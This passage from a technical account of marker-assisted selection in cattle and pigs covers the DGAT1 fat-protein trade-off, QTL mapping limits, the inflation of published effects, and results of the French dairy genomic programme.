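Even for DGAT1, researchers don't fully know how the variant works. Laboratory tests had shown that the K form of the enzyme makes more triglycerides, and for years most researchers considered the question settled. Fink, Lopdell and colleagues (2020), in *A new mechanism for a familiar mutation*, measured gene activity in the udders of 375 cows and found that cows with K also had more of the gene's RNA, the working copy from which cells make the enzyme. To check whether a neighbouring variant was responsible, they put two versions of the gene that differed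 only at K232A into cultured udder cells. The cells processed RNA from the K version more efficiently. Fink and colleagues conclude that the variant may affect both the quality and the quantity of the enzyme, though nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Breeders can still use the test, because it predicts the fat content of the milk either way.

### Why a large effect on milk was worth little

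When the team announced the discovery, the dairy industry expected to profit from it. Chris Moller, who ran an ingredients business of the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra, told the NZ Herald that it would benefit farmers, manufacturers and marketers. He said milk with more protein would be valuable because fat was always hard to sell.

But breeders who chose A would gain protein and lose fat, and those who chose K would get the reverse. Ordinary selection can improve both together, because cows with high fat yields generally have high protein yields too.

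On the Dutch figures, an extra copy of K gives 10.5 kg more fat and 5.6 kg less protein. If a dairy pays only for fat and protein, these cancel out when a kilogram of protein is worth about 1.9 times as much as a kilogram of fat. The farmer should prefer A if protein is worth more than that or if the dairy also pays for volume, and K if protein is worth less or if the dairy deducts money for the water it has to transport and remove.

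Grisart and colleagues found that the variant made almost no difference to the indexes that Dutch and New Zealand breeders used to rank animals on overall merit. A Dutch breeder who learned that a calf had two copies of K would know a good deal about its daughters' milk, but this would hardly help the breeder decide whether to keep the calf. Kinghorn recommends that, before selecting on a gene, breeders find out how each version affects every commercially important trait in each environment. For DGAT1, they also needed to know what dairies would pay for fat and protein several years later, when the calf's daughters began producing milk.

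Breeders' aims have changed before, probably shifting the frequency of the variant. The chromosomes carrying K in Dutch and New Zealand cattle fall into a few groups, and those within each group are alike over long stretches, as they would be if K had spread quickly and recently. The team suggested that K spread after the 1950s, when breeders began to select for total fat instead of total milk and artificial insemination became widespread. In US Holsteins, selection for milk volume has favoured A. K was on about 70 per cent of chromosomes in the New Zealand cows of the 2002 study. *Assessment of the genomic variation in a cattle population* reports it on only 2 per cent in a sample of Fleckvieh, a central European breed.

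A DGAT1 test can still be profitable for a breeder whose market has a firm preference, but most of its value depends on milk prices.

### The oestrogen receptor marker

Pig breeders wanted a DNA test for litter size because the trait has a low heritability and cannot be observed in boars. In 1996 Max Rothschild of Iowa State University and his colleagues reported a promising marker in the gene for the oestrogen receptor, which they had chosen because of the hormone's role in reproduction. They worked with lines that were half Meishan, a Chinese breed with very large litters. Sows with two copies of the better version of the marker had 2.3 more piglets in their first litter than sows with none, and an average of 1.5 more per litter over all their litters.

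Breeding companies took up the marker. In *Marker assisted selection*, Visscher, van der Beek and Haley mention litter size among the traits for which livestock breeders were already using markers in crosses and recently created lines. But later results were inconsistent. At a Beef Improvement Federation workshop in December 2003, Dekkers reported that some studies had found no effect, and that the effect seemed to depend on the line of pigs and their environment.

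Dekkers classed the litter-size marker as a linkage disequilibrium (LD) marker, which can predict litter size only where it remains associated with a causal variant. In a line recently created by crossing two breeds, long pieces of chromosome from each breed are still intact, so a marker can be inherited with a gene some distance away. In another line, the same version of the marker may accompany a different version of that gene. This would explain why sows in one herd had larger litters and sows elsewhere did not.

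Chance could also produce such a pattern, as it did for many mapped loci. If litter size has a standard deviation of three piglets, comparing 50 sows of each type, with one litter per sow, gives a standard error of 0.6 piglets for the difference. A study of that size would usually miss a true difference of half a piglet and could easily show a difference of one piglet where none existed.

Either way, a company could not rely on the published effect. It had to compare the litters of its own sows, in its own conditions, and keep doing so as the line changed. The marker nevertheless kept its reputation, and *Pig Genome Editing for Agriculture* still lists the oestrogen receptor among the genes breeders can select on.

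### What made a test useful

The RYR1 and BLAD tests worked because each variant did serious harm, the test detected the variant itself, and few breeders had reason to keep it. The DGAT1 variant also has a large effect and a direct test, but breeders disagreed about which version they wanted. Pig breeders wanted more piglets, but could not be sure that selecting on the oestrogen receptor marker would produce them.

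A direct test can also miss animals if several variants have the same effect. At the same workshop, Mark Thallman of the US Meat Animal Research Center gave the example of the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. Cattle with a defective copy develop more muscle, but different mutations can disable the gene, so an animal may test normal for one mutation while carrying another. Thallman warned that such errors could be rare but very large, and that breeders might not notice them for a long time. Pig breeders were fortunate that the five breeds shared one RYR1 mutation.

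Thallman's own centre had a similar problem with a test for tender beef. His colleagues had found a QTL on chromosome 29 near the gene for calpain, an enzyme that softens meat after slaughter, and based the test on two positions in that gene. They then studied the calves of a Brahman × Hereford bull, using markers on either side of the gene to tell which of his two chromosomes each calf had inherited. Calves with one chromosome had tougher meat than calves with the other, but the two chromosomes were identical at both test positions, so the test would have predicted no difference. The researchers discovered this only because they had kept measuring the meat, and they planned to add more positions to the test.

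The list of tests in commercial use that Dekkers presented at the workshop fits this experience. It includes direct tests for inherited defects, coat colour, resistance to certain diseases and the RN and RYR1 variants. For coat colour, as for defects, a breeder generally knows which version to choose. LD markers are most common for traits such as meat quality and litter size. Breeders used LE markers mainly in dairy cattle, where large families let them follow the markers.

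In his 2004 survey, Dekkers concluded that the industry's use of DNA information was growing but had not met early expectations. He described the prevailing attitude as "cautious optimism". The benefit was hard to measure because commercial breeders don't keep a comparable population in which nobody uses the tests. Breeders can use a direct or LD marker to check whether the version of a gene they want is becoming more common, but without such a population they can't tell whether the tests also speed up progress in a trait such as milk yield.

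A company could have good reason to use a test that added little genetic gain. Dekkers calculated what would happen if one company used a QTL with an effect of 0.3 genetic standard deviations to choose which young dairy bulls to progeny-test. Genetic gain among the best tenth of its tested bulls would rise by only 7 per cent, but the company would have 30 per cent more bulls in the top 1 per cent of the market, where farmers buy most of their semen.

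## Why a handful of mapped loci added so little

By June 2011 a public database listed 4,682 QTL for 376 cattle traits, collected from 274 publications. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, which gives these figures, adds that some entries were probably duplicates and that some QTL were mapped too poorly to be useful in practice. Breeders had used very few of them, partly because geneticists had studied too few animals, a problem that larger studies later largely corrected. But a few loci account for only a small part of the differences between animals in a polygenic trait, so even perfect tests for them can improve a prediction only modestly.

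### Locating a QTL to within a third of a chromosome

Geneticists found most dairy QTL by comparing the sons of a popular bull, a method called the granddaughter design. They genotype the bull and his sons, and score each son from the milk records of his daughters, the bull's granddaughters, who are not genotyped. Michel Georges and colleagues published the first scan of the whole cattle genome in 1995. It covered 14 families of US Holsteins with 1,518 sons, according to *Quantitative trait loci mapping in dairy cattle* (Khatkar and colleagues, 2004).

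The design gets a lot of information from little laboratory work. *Casein haplotypes and their association with milk production traits* used 18 Norwegian families with 716 sons and 507,000 granddaughters, so each son's figure was an average over about 700 cows. But geneticists locate a QTL by finding sons in which an exchange between the grandsire's chromosomes has separated it from a marker, and extra granddaughters do not create more of these exchanges. Among 400 sons, only about four will have an exchange within any given centimorgan. Even then, a son's figure does not clearly show which version of the QTL he received, because all his other genes also affect that figure.

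Weller gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty:

width of the 95% interval = 3,073 ÷ (d² × N)

The width is a recombination percentage, d is the effect of the QTL in standard deviations of the sons' figures, and N is the number of sons. If d is 0.5 and N is 400, the interval is 3,073 ÷ 100, or about 31 per cent recombination. The map distance is slightly larger, roughly 35 centimorgans, because a second exchange sometimes undoes the first. An average cattle chromosome is about 100 centimorgans long and carries around eight genes per centimorgan, so the QTL could be anywhere in about a third of a chromosome, among some 280 genes.

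Because d is squared, a QTL with half the effect needs four times as many sons for the same precision. Narrowing the interval to 5 per cent would take about 2,500 sons for a d of 0.5 and nearly 10,000 for a d of 0.25. The families in the 1995 scan had 108 sons on average, and a given QTL could be detected in only some families. Khatkar and colleagues concluded that genome scans could at best locate a QTL to within 20 centimorgans or more, which they considered too imprecise for marker-assisted selection.

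Breeders could still select on such a long stretch within a family, since most sons inherit it in one or two pieces. But until they knew the location better, they depended on LE markers and had to work out the linkage phase in each family. They also risked mistaking two QTL for one. When Khatkar and colleagues combined 13 reports of a QTL for milk yield on chromosome 6, the results best fitted two QTL 38 centimorgans apart. One of the original studies had found families in which the better version of one QTL lay on the same copy of the chromosome as the worse version of the other. In those families, a breeder who selected for the whole stretch would gain at one QTL and lose at the other.

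More data and denser markers largely solved this problem. In a whole population, geneticists can use exchanges between chromosomes from many past generations as well as the last one. Pausch, Emmerling and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of sequence-based association studies across three cattle breeds reveals 25 QTL*, narrowed QTL for fat and protein percentage to single DNA letters. Van den Berg, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-analysis for milk fat and protein percentage using imputed sequence variant genotypes*, searched for causal variants for the same traits in 94,321 cattle from eight breeds.

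### Why published effects were too large

Geneticists reported an effect only if it passed a threshold of statistical significance, and this made the published effects too large on average. Take a QTL where each copy of the better version truly raises a trait by 0.2 standard deviations. If a study estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3, the study will detect the QTL only when chance pushes the estimate up by at least one standard error. That happens about 16 per cent of the time, and the estimates that pass average 0.35. The same calculation for other true effects gives:

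| True effect (standard deviations) | Chance of passing the threshold | Average reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.51 |

Geneticists call this overestimation the Beavis effect, after the plant geneticist William Beavis. A breeder who reads a reported effect of about 0.35 can hardly tell from that figure whether the true effect is 0.3, 0.1 or zero. *Genome-Wide Evaluation of Populations* (Daetwyler, 2009) lists overestimation among the reasons QTL were used so little. Breeders had to estimate each effect again in a new sample of animals before they could rely on it.

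A stricter threshold makes the bias worse. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.3, a study would detect the QTL with a true effect of 0.2 only 2 per cent of the time, and when it did, the estimated effect would average 0.44. But geneticists needed strict thresholds because they made so many comparisons. Testing 100 chromosome segments for five milk traits in 14 families takes 7,000 comparisons, and at a significance level of 1 per cent, about 70 would pass by chance even if no QTL existed.

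Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *The distribution of the effects of genes affecting quantitative traits in livestock*, estimated how inflated the published effects were. They pooled 32 significant effects from pig experiments and 50 from dairy cattle, and assumed that a given sire carried two different versions of a QTL in only one segment in ten. They calculated that a reported effect of 0.4 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1, was too high by 22 per cent in dairy cattle and 25 per cent in pigs. Most reported effects above one standard deviation had standard errors around 0.25, and an effect of one standard deviation with that error was too high by 55 per cent in dairy cattle and 70 per cent in pigs.

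This problem also shrinks as studies get larger. With four times as many animals, the standard error in the example falls to 0.05, and geneticists can lower the threshold to 0.15 without getting more false positives. They would then detect the QTL 84 per cent of the time and, when they did, report its effect as 0.21 on average.

### Which findings held up

By the mid-2000s, geneticists had reported significant QTL on all 29 non-sex chromosomes in cattle. Weller notes that most of these effects had appeared in only one study. Khatkar and colleagues reviewed 55 papers, 28 of which gave enough detail to combine, and found consensus positions for milk traits on seven chromosomes (1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 14 and 20).

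The other 22 chromosomes had too few usable reports to combine, so the QTL reported there were not refuted. The evidence was also thin for some of the seven chromosomes whose reports were combined. Chromosome 10 had only two reports, and the two QTL for milk yield on chromosome 6 explained an estimated 4.2 and 3.6 per cent of the variation in yield, with standard errors of 3.1 and 5.6. Some studies had used the same families, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate populations.

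Denser markers alone did not help much. Daetwyler and colleagues at the University of Guelph genotyped 484 Holstein bulls with a chip that covered nearly 10,000 positions and found 102 potential QTL for seven traits. Only 20 of these were close to previously reported QTL.

Many of the unrepeated findings were probably false, but small studies would also fail to repeat real ones. If each of six studies has a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real QTL, there is a 35 per cent chance that none will detect it and a 40 per cent chance that exactly one will. Only about a quarter of such QTL would appear in two or more studies. Some QTL may also vary in one breed and not in another. *Meta-analysis of six dairy cattle breeds reveals biologically relevant candidate genes* predicts this for resistance to mastitis, an udder infection, because breeders have selected strongly within each breed.

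Breeders therefore had to check such a QTL in their own populations, as with the litter-size marker in pigs. A proper check needed more animals than the original search, because the true effect was probably smaller than the published one. French geneticists eventually had enough animals. *Confirmed effects of candidate variants for milk production* describes how they searched for QTL in 10,871 bulls of three breeds, then checked the results in 85,303 younger cows and confirmed 54 QTL for milk production, udder shape and udder health.

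### The ceiling on what known loci can add

Even if geneticists had located every reported QTL exactly, breeders would have gained only as much as those loci contribute to the differences between animals. To see how much that is, divide an animal's breeding value into the part due to known loci, which carry a share q of the genetic variation, and the part due to all its other genes. Without markers, the pedigree predicts both parts with reliability r². With markers, breeders can predict the known part with a higher reliability, ρ (rho), while their prediction of the rest stays the same. The overall reliability becomes qρ + (1 − q)r², so the markers add

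added reliability = q × (ρ − r²)

The reliability (r²) of a newborn calf's predicted breeding value is often about 0.3. If its father has a hundred daughters and a reliability of 0.88, and its mother has one milk record and a reliability of 0.28, the average of their breeding values predicts the calf's with a reliability of (0.88 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.29. Suppose the known loci account for 15 per cent of the genetic variation and breeders can predict their contribution with a reliability of 0.6. The markers then add 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.045, which raises overall reliability from 0.30 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.55 to 0.59. Because genetic gain is proportional to accuracy, selection among such calves becomes about 7 per cent more effective, near the lower end of the 5 to 20 per cent that most dairy studies had forecast.

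The formula assumes that the pedigree predicts both parts equally well, that the two parts vary independently, and that markers for the known loci don't help predict the effects of the other genes. Selection makes the two parts slightly dependent, because an animal with poor versions of the known loci becomes a parent only if the rest of its genes are unusually good. Good and bad genes therefore tend to offset each other among the parents, which would make the known loci a little less useful than the formula implies.

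Better tests can improve selection only to a limited extent. If breeders knew the contribution of these loci perfectly, ρ would be 1 and the markers would add 0.105 to a calf's reliability, making selection about 16 per cent more effective. For a bull with a hundred daughters, perfect tests would add only 0.018. To double a calf's reliability from 0.3 to 0.6, breeders would need perfect tests for loci that account for 43 per cent of the genetic variation.

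The number of QTL needed to explain a given share of the genetic variance depends on their effects and on how common each version is. A QTL contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the variance of a trait, where p is the frequency of the better version and a is the effect of one copy. If a is 0.2 standard deviations and the two versions are equally common, the QTL explains 2 per cent of the trait's total variance. With a heritability of 0.28, that is about 7 per cent of the genetic variance, so two such QTL explain roughly the 15 per cent in the example.

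A breeder who trusted the reported effect of 0.35 would estimate the share of those two QTL at 44 per cent and expect three times the benefit. Selection also reduces a QTL's true contribution. Once the better version reaches a frequency of 90 per cent, the QTL contributes about a third as much variation as it did at 50 per cent.

### How gene effects are distributed

Early estimates of how many loci had large effects were fairly encouraging for the idea that a few could carry a large share of the variation. Hayes and Goddard described the effects in their pooled data with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can represent anything from equal effects to a few large effects among many small ones. After allowing for error in the published estimates and for small QTL that studies had missed, they estimated that the average true effect was 0.08 standard deviations in dairy cattle and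 0.13 in pigs, compared with averages of 0.32 and 0.42 among the published effects.

From the same data, they estimated that a dairy bull carries two different versions of about ten QTL for a typical trait, and that 50 to 100 QTL vary in the whole population. The largest 17 per cent of these would explain 90 per cent of the genetic variation. If that were right and geneticists could find the loci, breeders could predict a trait well from ten or fifteen of them.

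The experiments of the time could generally detect only QTL with effects of at least 0.35 standard deviations. Hayes and Goddard calculated that even a complete and error-free list of such QTL would explain at most 58 per cent of the genetic variation in dairy cattle and 20 per cent in pigs. The two dairy scans they used to estimate the number of QTL had found only 0.14 and 0.36 QTL per bull for each trait, when each bull should have had about ten.

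To explain 90 per cent of the variation, geneticists would have to detect effects as small as 0.1. For a 73 per cent chance of finding each QTL of that size, they would need 20 grandsires with 200 progeny-tested sons each, and 100 daughters per son. Israel tested about 50 bulls a year and would have needed 80 years to test those 4,000 sons, while Canada, which tested 500 a year, would have needed eight years.

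The estimate of 50 to 100 QTL was probably too low as well. Hayes and Goddard had no data on small effects and warned that there might be more of them than their distribution implied. That distribution also accounted for about 30 per cent less genetic variation within families than other studies had measured. If all the missing variation came from small QTL, those with effects above 0.35 would explain about 40 per cent of the variation in dairy cattle instead of 58. *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values* mentions a later estimate of 100 to 200 QTL and Goddard's remark that the true number was probably much higher because effects below a certain size can't be detected.

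Once laboratories could type tens of thousands of markers, geneticists no longer had to infer the distribution from published findings. Hayes, Pryce and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Architecture of Complex Traits and Accuracy of Genomic Prediction*, divided the Holstein genome into segments of 50 neighbouring markers, each about 3.35 million DNA letters long. They estimated how much of the genetic variation each segment explained, accounting for the rest of the genome, then corrected for the small amount that a segment with no effect would seem to explain by chance.

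The results differed a good deal among the three traits studied. For the fat percentage of milk, three segments each explained between about 5 and 38 per cent of the variation, with the largest effect coming from the region around DGAT1, and a great many others had tiny effects. The proportion of black in a bull's coat also had a few substantial loci, three of which together explained 24 per cent of the variation, but 96 per cent of the segments explained less than 0.1 per cent each. No segment had a large effect on overall type, a score for a cow's build. For both type and coat colour, the segments that explained less than 0.1 per cent each added up to about half the variation. These shares are approximate, because the segments next to a large locus pick up some of its effect and the totals come to more than 100 per cent.

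Hayes and colleagues also tested how many markers they needed to predict each trait. For coat colour, fewer than ten markers were nearly as accurate as all 43,115, so a handful of loci can be enough for some traits. The other markers added little partly because the team had coat records for only 327 bulls, too few to estimate small effects well. For type, they needed 2,000 markers to get above 90 per cent of the full accuracy. They had also tried to find individual markers for type in one group of bulls and confirm them in another, but almost all the markers that passed both tests were probably false positives.

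Other traits lie between these extremes. In an analysis of 1,563 laying hens, Dekkers and his colleagues divided the genome into about 1,000 windows. Fewer than 50 windows captured half of the marker-based variation in egg weight, compared with fewer than 100 for the number of eggs and more than 320 for shell strength. In *Genetic architecture of quantitative traits in beef cattle*, the largest effects on traits such as carcass weight explained up to 4.8 per cent of the variation among animals, while most variants had effects close to zero.

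Human geneticists had much larger samples but got a similar result. Hill points out that nearly 50 loci for height, probably among the most important ones, together explained only about 5 per cent of the genetic variation. If a livestock trait had the same distribution, perfect tests for 50 loci would raise the reliability of a calf's estimated breeding value from 0.30 to 0.335.

More data does not solve this part of the problem. A larger study will find more loci, but most of the new ones have smaller effects than those already known, so each adds less to the prediction. To capture most of the variation in a trait such as type or shell strength, breeders would have to track hundreds of loci, many with effects too small to confirm individually.

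### Crosses, costs and competing traits

Breeders of pigs, poultry and beef cattle faced a further difficulty, which Dekkers lists first among the reasons why breeders made so little use of QTL. Most studies searched in experimental crosses instead of in the herds and flocks that breeders were trying to improve. QTL are easier to detect in crosses, but those found there may not vary within a breed. Some of the pig studies that Hayes and Goddard used crossed wild boar with Large Whites. Such a cross can reveal a gene that makes Large Whites leaner than wild boar, but if all Large Whites already have the better version, its q within the breed is zero and their breeders gain nothing from testing for it.

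Dairy geneticists avoided this problem from the start by studying the breeding population itself, using the granddaughter design. Marker-assisted selection still added little in dairy cattle, so the use of crosses can't be the main explanation.

Genotyping costs limited the size of the studies and the number of animals that breeders could test afterwards. Kinghorn estimated that testing one calf for about 50 markers cost $120 to $150. By 2012, according to Dekkers, testing for tens of thousands of markers cost less than $150. At the earlier price, breeders needed a large benefit from each locus to justify the test, and few loci provided one.

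Cheaper tests could not change how a gene affects several traits at once. DGAT1 accounts for 64 per cent of the genetic variation in fat percentage among Dutch bulls. By the formula above, a perfect test for it would raise the reliability of a calf's estimated breeding value for that trait from 0.30 to about 0.75. But the test would hardly help a breeder rank calves on overall merit, because of the trade-off between fat and protein.

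Genes with large effects that still vary after decades of selection may often involve this kind of trade-off. If one version of a gene is better for every trait breeders care about, selection on ordinary records will already have made it common.

Even a QTL without that drawback improves prediction for only some of the traits that matter. If a breeding goal has five unrelated traits that contribute equally to the variation in profit, markers that add 0.045 to the reliability for one trait add only 0.009 to the reliability for the whole goal, and accuracy rises by 1.5 per cent.

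## The French dairy programme, 2000 to 2010

French dairy breeders used marker-assisted selection nationally for about seven years, and geneticists later checked its predictions against the milk records of the bulls' daughters. It is the best documented of the large programmes. *Genomic Selection In French Dairy Cattle* (Boichard, Guillaume and colleagues, 2010) is an insider account. The public research institute INRA, the genotyping laboratory Labogena and UNCEIA, the national union of artificial insemination cooperatives, ran the programme for eight breeding companies and the Holstein, Normande and Montbéliarde breeds.

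Some accounts date the start to 2000 and others to 2001. The partners set up the programme at the end of 2000, and the companies began using it in 2001 to decide which young bulls to progeny-test.

### Fourteen regions and 45 markers

The partners chose 14 chromosome regions, mainly from an earlier search for QTL in the same breeds. Each region was 5 to 30 centimorgans long, and they traced it with three or four markers, for a total of 45. They treated all 45 as LE markers and used them only within families.

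The programme evaluated animals with Fernando and Grossman's model, using four or five QTL for each milk trait. It needed relatives with both marker data and records to estimate the QTL effects. About half of the more than 70,000 animals it genotyped in seven years were such relatives. The rest were candidates for selection, calves between a month and a year old, from which breeders chose males for progeny testing and females as possible mothers of bulls.

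The companies learned to collect more useful data. At first they did not type groups of a sire's daughters. The share of male candidates' mothers that they had typed rose from 61 per cent in April 2004 to 78 per cent in April 2006. The team also replaced some markers with more informative ones.

### What the markers added

Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation by simulation of the efficiency of the French marker-assisted selection program*, estimated how much these markers improved the predictions. They kept the programme's real pedigrees and marker data and the actual list of animals with records, but replaced the records themselves with simulated ones. Since they had also simulated the true breeding values, they could measure reliability directly. They repeated the exercise 100 times for each trait, with the data available in April 2004 and again with the data from April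 2006:

| Trait | Genetic variation assigned to the QTL | Added reliability, 2004 | Reliability without markers, 2006 | Reliability with markers, 2006 | Added reliability, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 40% | 0.033 | 0.313 | 0.361 | 0.048 |
| Fat yield | 50% | 0.015 | 0.310 | 0.373 | 0.063 |
| Protein yield | 35% | 0.019 | 0.303 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| Fat percentage | 60% | 0.094 | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.111 |
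| Protein percentage | 50% | 0.087 | 0.342 | 0.418 | 0.076 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest gain in 2006 as 0.114 instead of 0.111.

These gains are small considering how much variation the simulation assigned to the QTL. By the formula for added reliability, knowing each calf's QTL effects for milk yield perfectly would have given a gain of 0.40 × (1 − 0.313) = 0.27. The markers gave 0.048, less than a fifth of that. Often they could not show which copy of a QTL a calf had inherited, and even when they could, the family had few records for estimating that copy's effect.

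Markers helped more when more of a sire's daughters had been genotyped. In the 2004 data, they added 0.062 to the reliability for milk yield if the calf's sire had at least 20 genotyped daughters with records, and 0.036 if he did not. Only 11 of the 72 sires had that many, although those 11 had fathered a fifth of the candidate calves.

Researchers could not test the method on real bulls until the bulls' daughters gave milk. Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues (2008), in *Correlations of marker-assisted breeding values with progeny-test breeding values*, studied the first 899 Holstein bulls to reach that stage. They predicted each bull's breeding value from the information available in April 2004, with and without markers, and compared both predictions with his daughters' records as of 2007. Markers raised the correlation by an average of 0.043 across the production traits. The increase was only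 0.001 for protein yield but 0.103 for fat percentage, which DGAT1 strongly affects.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit, because the average of a bull's daughters reflects both his breeding value and chance effects that no DNA test could predict. A prediction's correlation with that average is roughly its accuracy multiplied by the square root of the average's reliability. In the simulation for 2004, markers raised the accuracy for milk yield by 0.030, but the correlation with simulated daughter records rose by only 0.026. A similar correction to the field result would raise the average gain from 0.043 to about 0.05, which is still modest.

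The test may also have missed some benefit because the companies had already used marker predictions to reject some calves, and those calves never had daughters to compare.

Chance also affects the result from a single batch of bulls. For protein yield, the simulated gain in correlation averaged 0.016 but ranged from −0.021 to 0.056 over the 100 repeats, so a result of 0.001 is unsurprising. The simulated gains for the five traits averaged 0.036, slightly less than the 0.043 in the field, so the programme was working about as well as its designers had expected.

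### How a small gain paid for itself

The companies used the extra accuracy mainly to save money. They could choose better among young calves, so they sent 15 per cent fewer bulls to progeny testing. *Genomic selection in French dairy cattle* (Boichard, Guillaume and colleagues, 2012) reports that they lost no genetic gain by doing so. The savings exceeded the cost of the programme.

A rough calculation shows how that was possible. The programme typed about 10,000 animals a year. At Kinghorn's price of $120 to $150 per animal for about 50 markers, this would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. Schaeffer estimates that testing a bull costs $50,000, so the same money would test 24 to 30 bulls. A country that had been testing 400 bulls a year would save 60 tests by cutting the number by 15 per cent. These are not French prices, and Kinghorn and Schaeffer may be using different dollars, but progeny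 testing was so expensive that even a weak early test could pay for itself.

German Holstein breeders also started a programme. Weller notes that it used a variant of the same statistical method. The method needs an estimate of QTL variation, and *Estimation of Quantitative Trait Loci Parameters for Milk Production Traits* (Szyda, Liu and colleagues, 2005) studied a QTL on chromosome 6 to provide one. The study had six markers spread over about 70 centimorgans, so the German geneticists were also working with long stretches of chromosome. The gains from their programme are much less well documented than those from the French one.

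### The 2008 version

In 2005 the French partners began a project called CartoFine to locate QTL more precisely, and planned to design their own SNP chip for it. In a pilot study they typed 1,800 bulls at 1,536 positions, most of them on chromosome 3, and concluded that they could locate a QTL to within about 1 centimorgan. In 2007, although work on their chip was well advanced, they dropped it and joined a North American consortium whose chip typed about 54,000 positions.

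With this chip they typed 3,200 progeny-tested bulls, 1,800 of them Holsteins, and searched for QTL affecting 25 traits. They followed chromosomes from father to son within each sire's family, as before, and also looked for short combinations of neighbouring markers, called haplotypes, that were associated with better or worse performance throughout a breed. The bulls' many mothers contributed most of the breed-wide evidence, because their chromosomes had been through many more exchanges.

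With a strict threshold, the team found 20 to 40 QTL per trait. They confirmed all the QTL used in the first programme but found that the earlier estimates of their effects had been too high. About 80 per cent of the QTL each explained between 1.5 and 6 per cent of the genetic variation, most commonly about 3 per cent. By contrast, the simulation of the first programme had assigned 20 per cent of the variation in fat yield to a single QTL on chromosome 26.

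The estimates fell again as more data came in. By 2012, Boichard and colleagues estimated that most of the QTL thought to be large each explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in a trait, with a few exceptions such as DGAT1. Smaller effects reduce how much a given set of QTL can predict. Thirty QTL that explain 3 per cent each would account for 90 per cent of the variation, but at 1.5 per cent each they would account for only 45 per cent.

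The new evaluation still added QTL effects to a residual polygenic value, but it now traced each QTL with a haplotype of about five neighbouring markers. A single SNP has only two versions, but five together can distinguish many more ancestral chromosomes. Two animals with the same haplotype have very probably inherited the same version of the QTL. The team could therefore estimate one effect for each haplotype across the whole breed, without working out the linkage phase in every family.

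Fritz, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Utilisation des résultats de cartographie fine de QTL en sélection*, simulated the difference this made for 576 young Holstein bulls. For milk yield they again assumed four QTL that explained 40 per cent of the genetic variation. Reliability rose from 0.32 without markers to 0.53 with them. This gain of 0.21 is more than four times the gain of 0.048 in the simulation of the first programme, and about three-quarters of what perfect knowledge of the four QTL would have added. The two simulations did not use the same bulls, but most of the improvement must have come from tracing the QTL better, because both assumed that the QTL explained the same share of the variation.

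They also had early results for 468 real bulls. They compared predictions made using only the information available in 2004 with the bulls' evaluations after progeny testing in 2008. The correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.64 for milk yield and from 0.52 to 0.77 for protein percentage, a much larger improvement than for the 899 bulls. The 468 bulls came from the group that CartoFine had typed, and the paper does not report whether the team had left them out when choosing the QTL. If they were included, the result is too favourable, because the QTL would have been chosen partly to fit the same records. But later tests that used separate groups of bulls for choosing the QTL and for checking the predictions also found large improvements.

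### Why the team kept to mapped loci

By then most other countries were preparing for genomic selection, which does not depend on mapped QTL. Boichard and colleagues admit that they probably preferred the older approach because they had experience with it. They already had a working system, and adding new markers to it was easier than replacing it.

They had scientific reasons too. The SNP that best predicts a trait may be some distance from the gene responsible, and exchanges between chromosomes can separate the two in later generations. They expected haplotypes close to a well-located QTL to stay reliable for longer, so breeders would not need to keep adding animals to the reference population (the animals with both genotypes and records). They also hoped that a QTL confirmed in several breeds would be useful in breeds too small to have a large reference population of their own.

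French geneticists had hoped to share QTL between breeds, but no more than a third of the QTL they found were common to more than one of the three breeds. Later, in a project called Gembal, they tried to combine the breeds' reference populations using a chip with 777,000 positions. Boichard, Croiseau and colleagues (2026), in *Bilan de la sélection génomique bovine en France*, report that information from one breed did not improve predictions in another. They think this is most likely because the combinations of markers and causal variants differ between breeds.

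The team estimated that their QTL explained around 60 per cent of the variation on average, and they predicted the rest from pedigree. The share that the QTL explained limited what the method could add.

### Two hundred loci, many of them doubtful

To raise that share, the team accepted more QTL, lowering the threshold until 200 to 300 loci qualified for each trait, with no more than one in every 4 million DNA letters. They knew that such a low threshold across so many tests would let in false positives, but predictions still improved strongly. Predictions were best with about 200 loci, no better with 250 or 300, and as accurate as those from every other method the team had tried. Boichard and colleagues described this optimum as preliminary.

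A list with many doubtful entries can work better than a list of well-established QTL, partly because a strict threshold also excludes many real QTL with small effects. Including these improves the prediction a little, and the false QTL that come with them do limited harm because the method pulls poorly supported effects towards zero.

A haplotype can help to predict breeding values even if there is no QTL where the team thought they had found one. Two half-brothers who share a haplotype from their father have usually also inherited a long piece of chromosome around it, along with any genes on that piece. Two hundred loci spread over 3,000 centimorgans are on average 15 centimorgans apart, about the spacing that family studies needed to cover the whole genome. Boichard and colleagues made this point in 2012, when their model had grown to between 300 and 700 regions per trait. The model targeted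 QTL, but it also captured relationships between animals, because one or two dozen haplotypes per chromosome cover the genome quite well.

By this stage, marker-assisted selection and genomic selection had become very similar. Boichard and colleagues explain that a model containing every true QTL is equivalent to a genomic model that weights each region by the variation it causes. Marker-assisted selection with 30 QTL gives weight to 30 regions and uses the pedigree to account for everything else. A longer list misses fewer important regions. The simplest form of genomic selection gives every region the same weight in advance. Equal weights are close to the truth for a trait that depends on very many small QTL, so the two methods should give similar predictions for it. Their predictions should differ more for a trait with a few large QTL, which equal weights do not allow for.

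Croiseau, Hoze and colleagues (2011), in *Description of the French genomic Marker Assisted by Selection program*, compared the methods in Holstein bulls whose daughter records had not contributed to the predictions. The table gives the correlations between predictions and daughter records:

| Trait | Pedigree only | Genomic selection with equal weights | French method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
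| Protein yield | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Fat yield | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Protein percentage | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fat percentage | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
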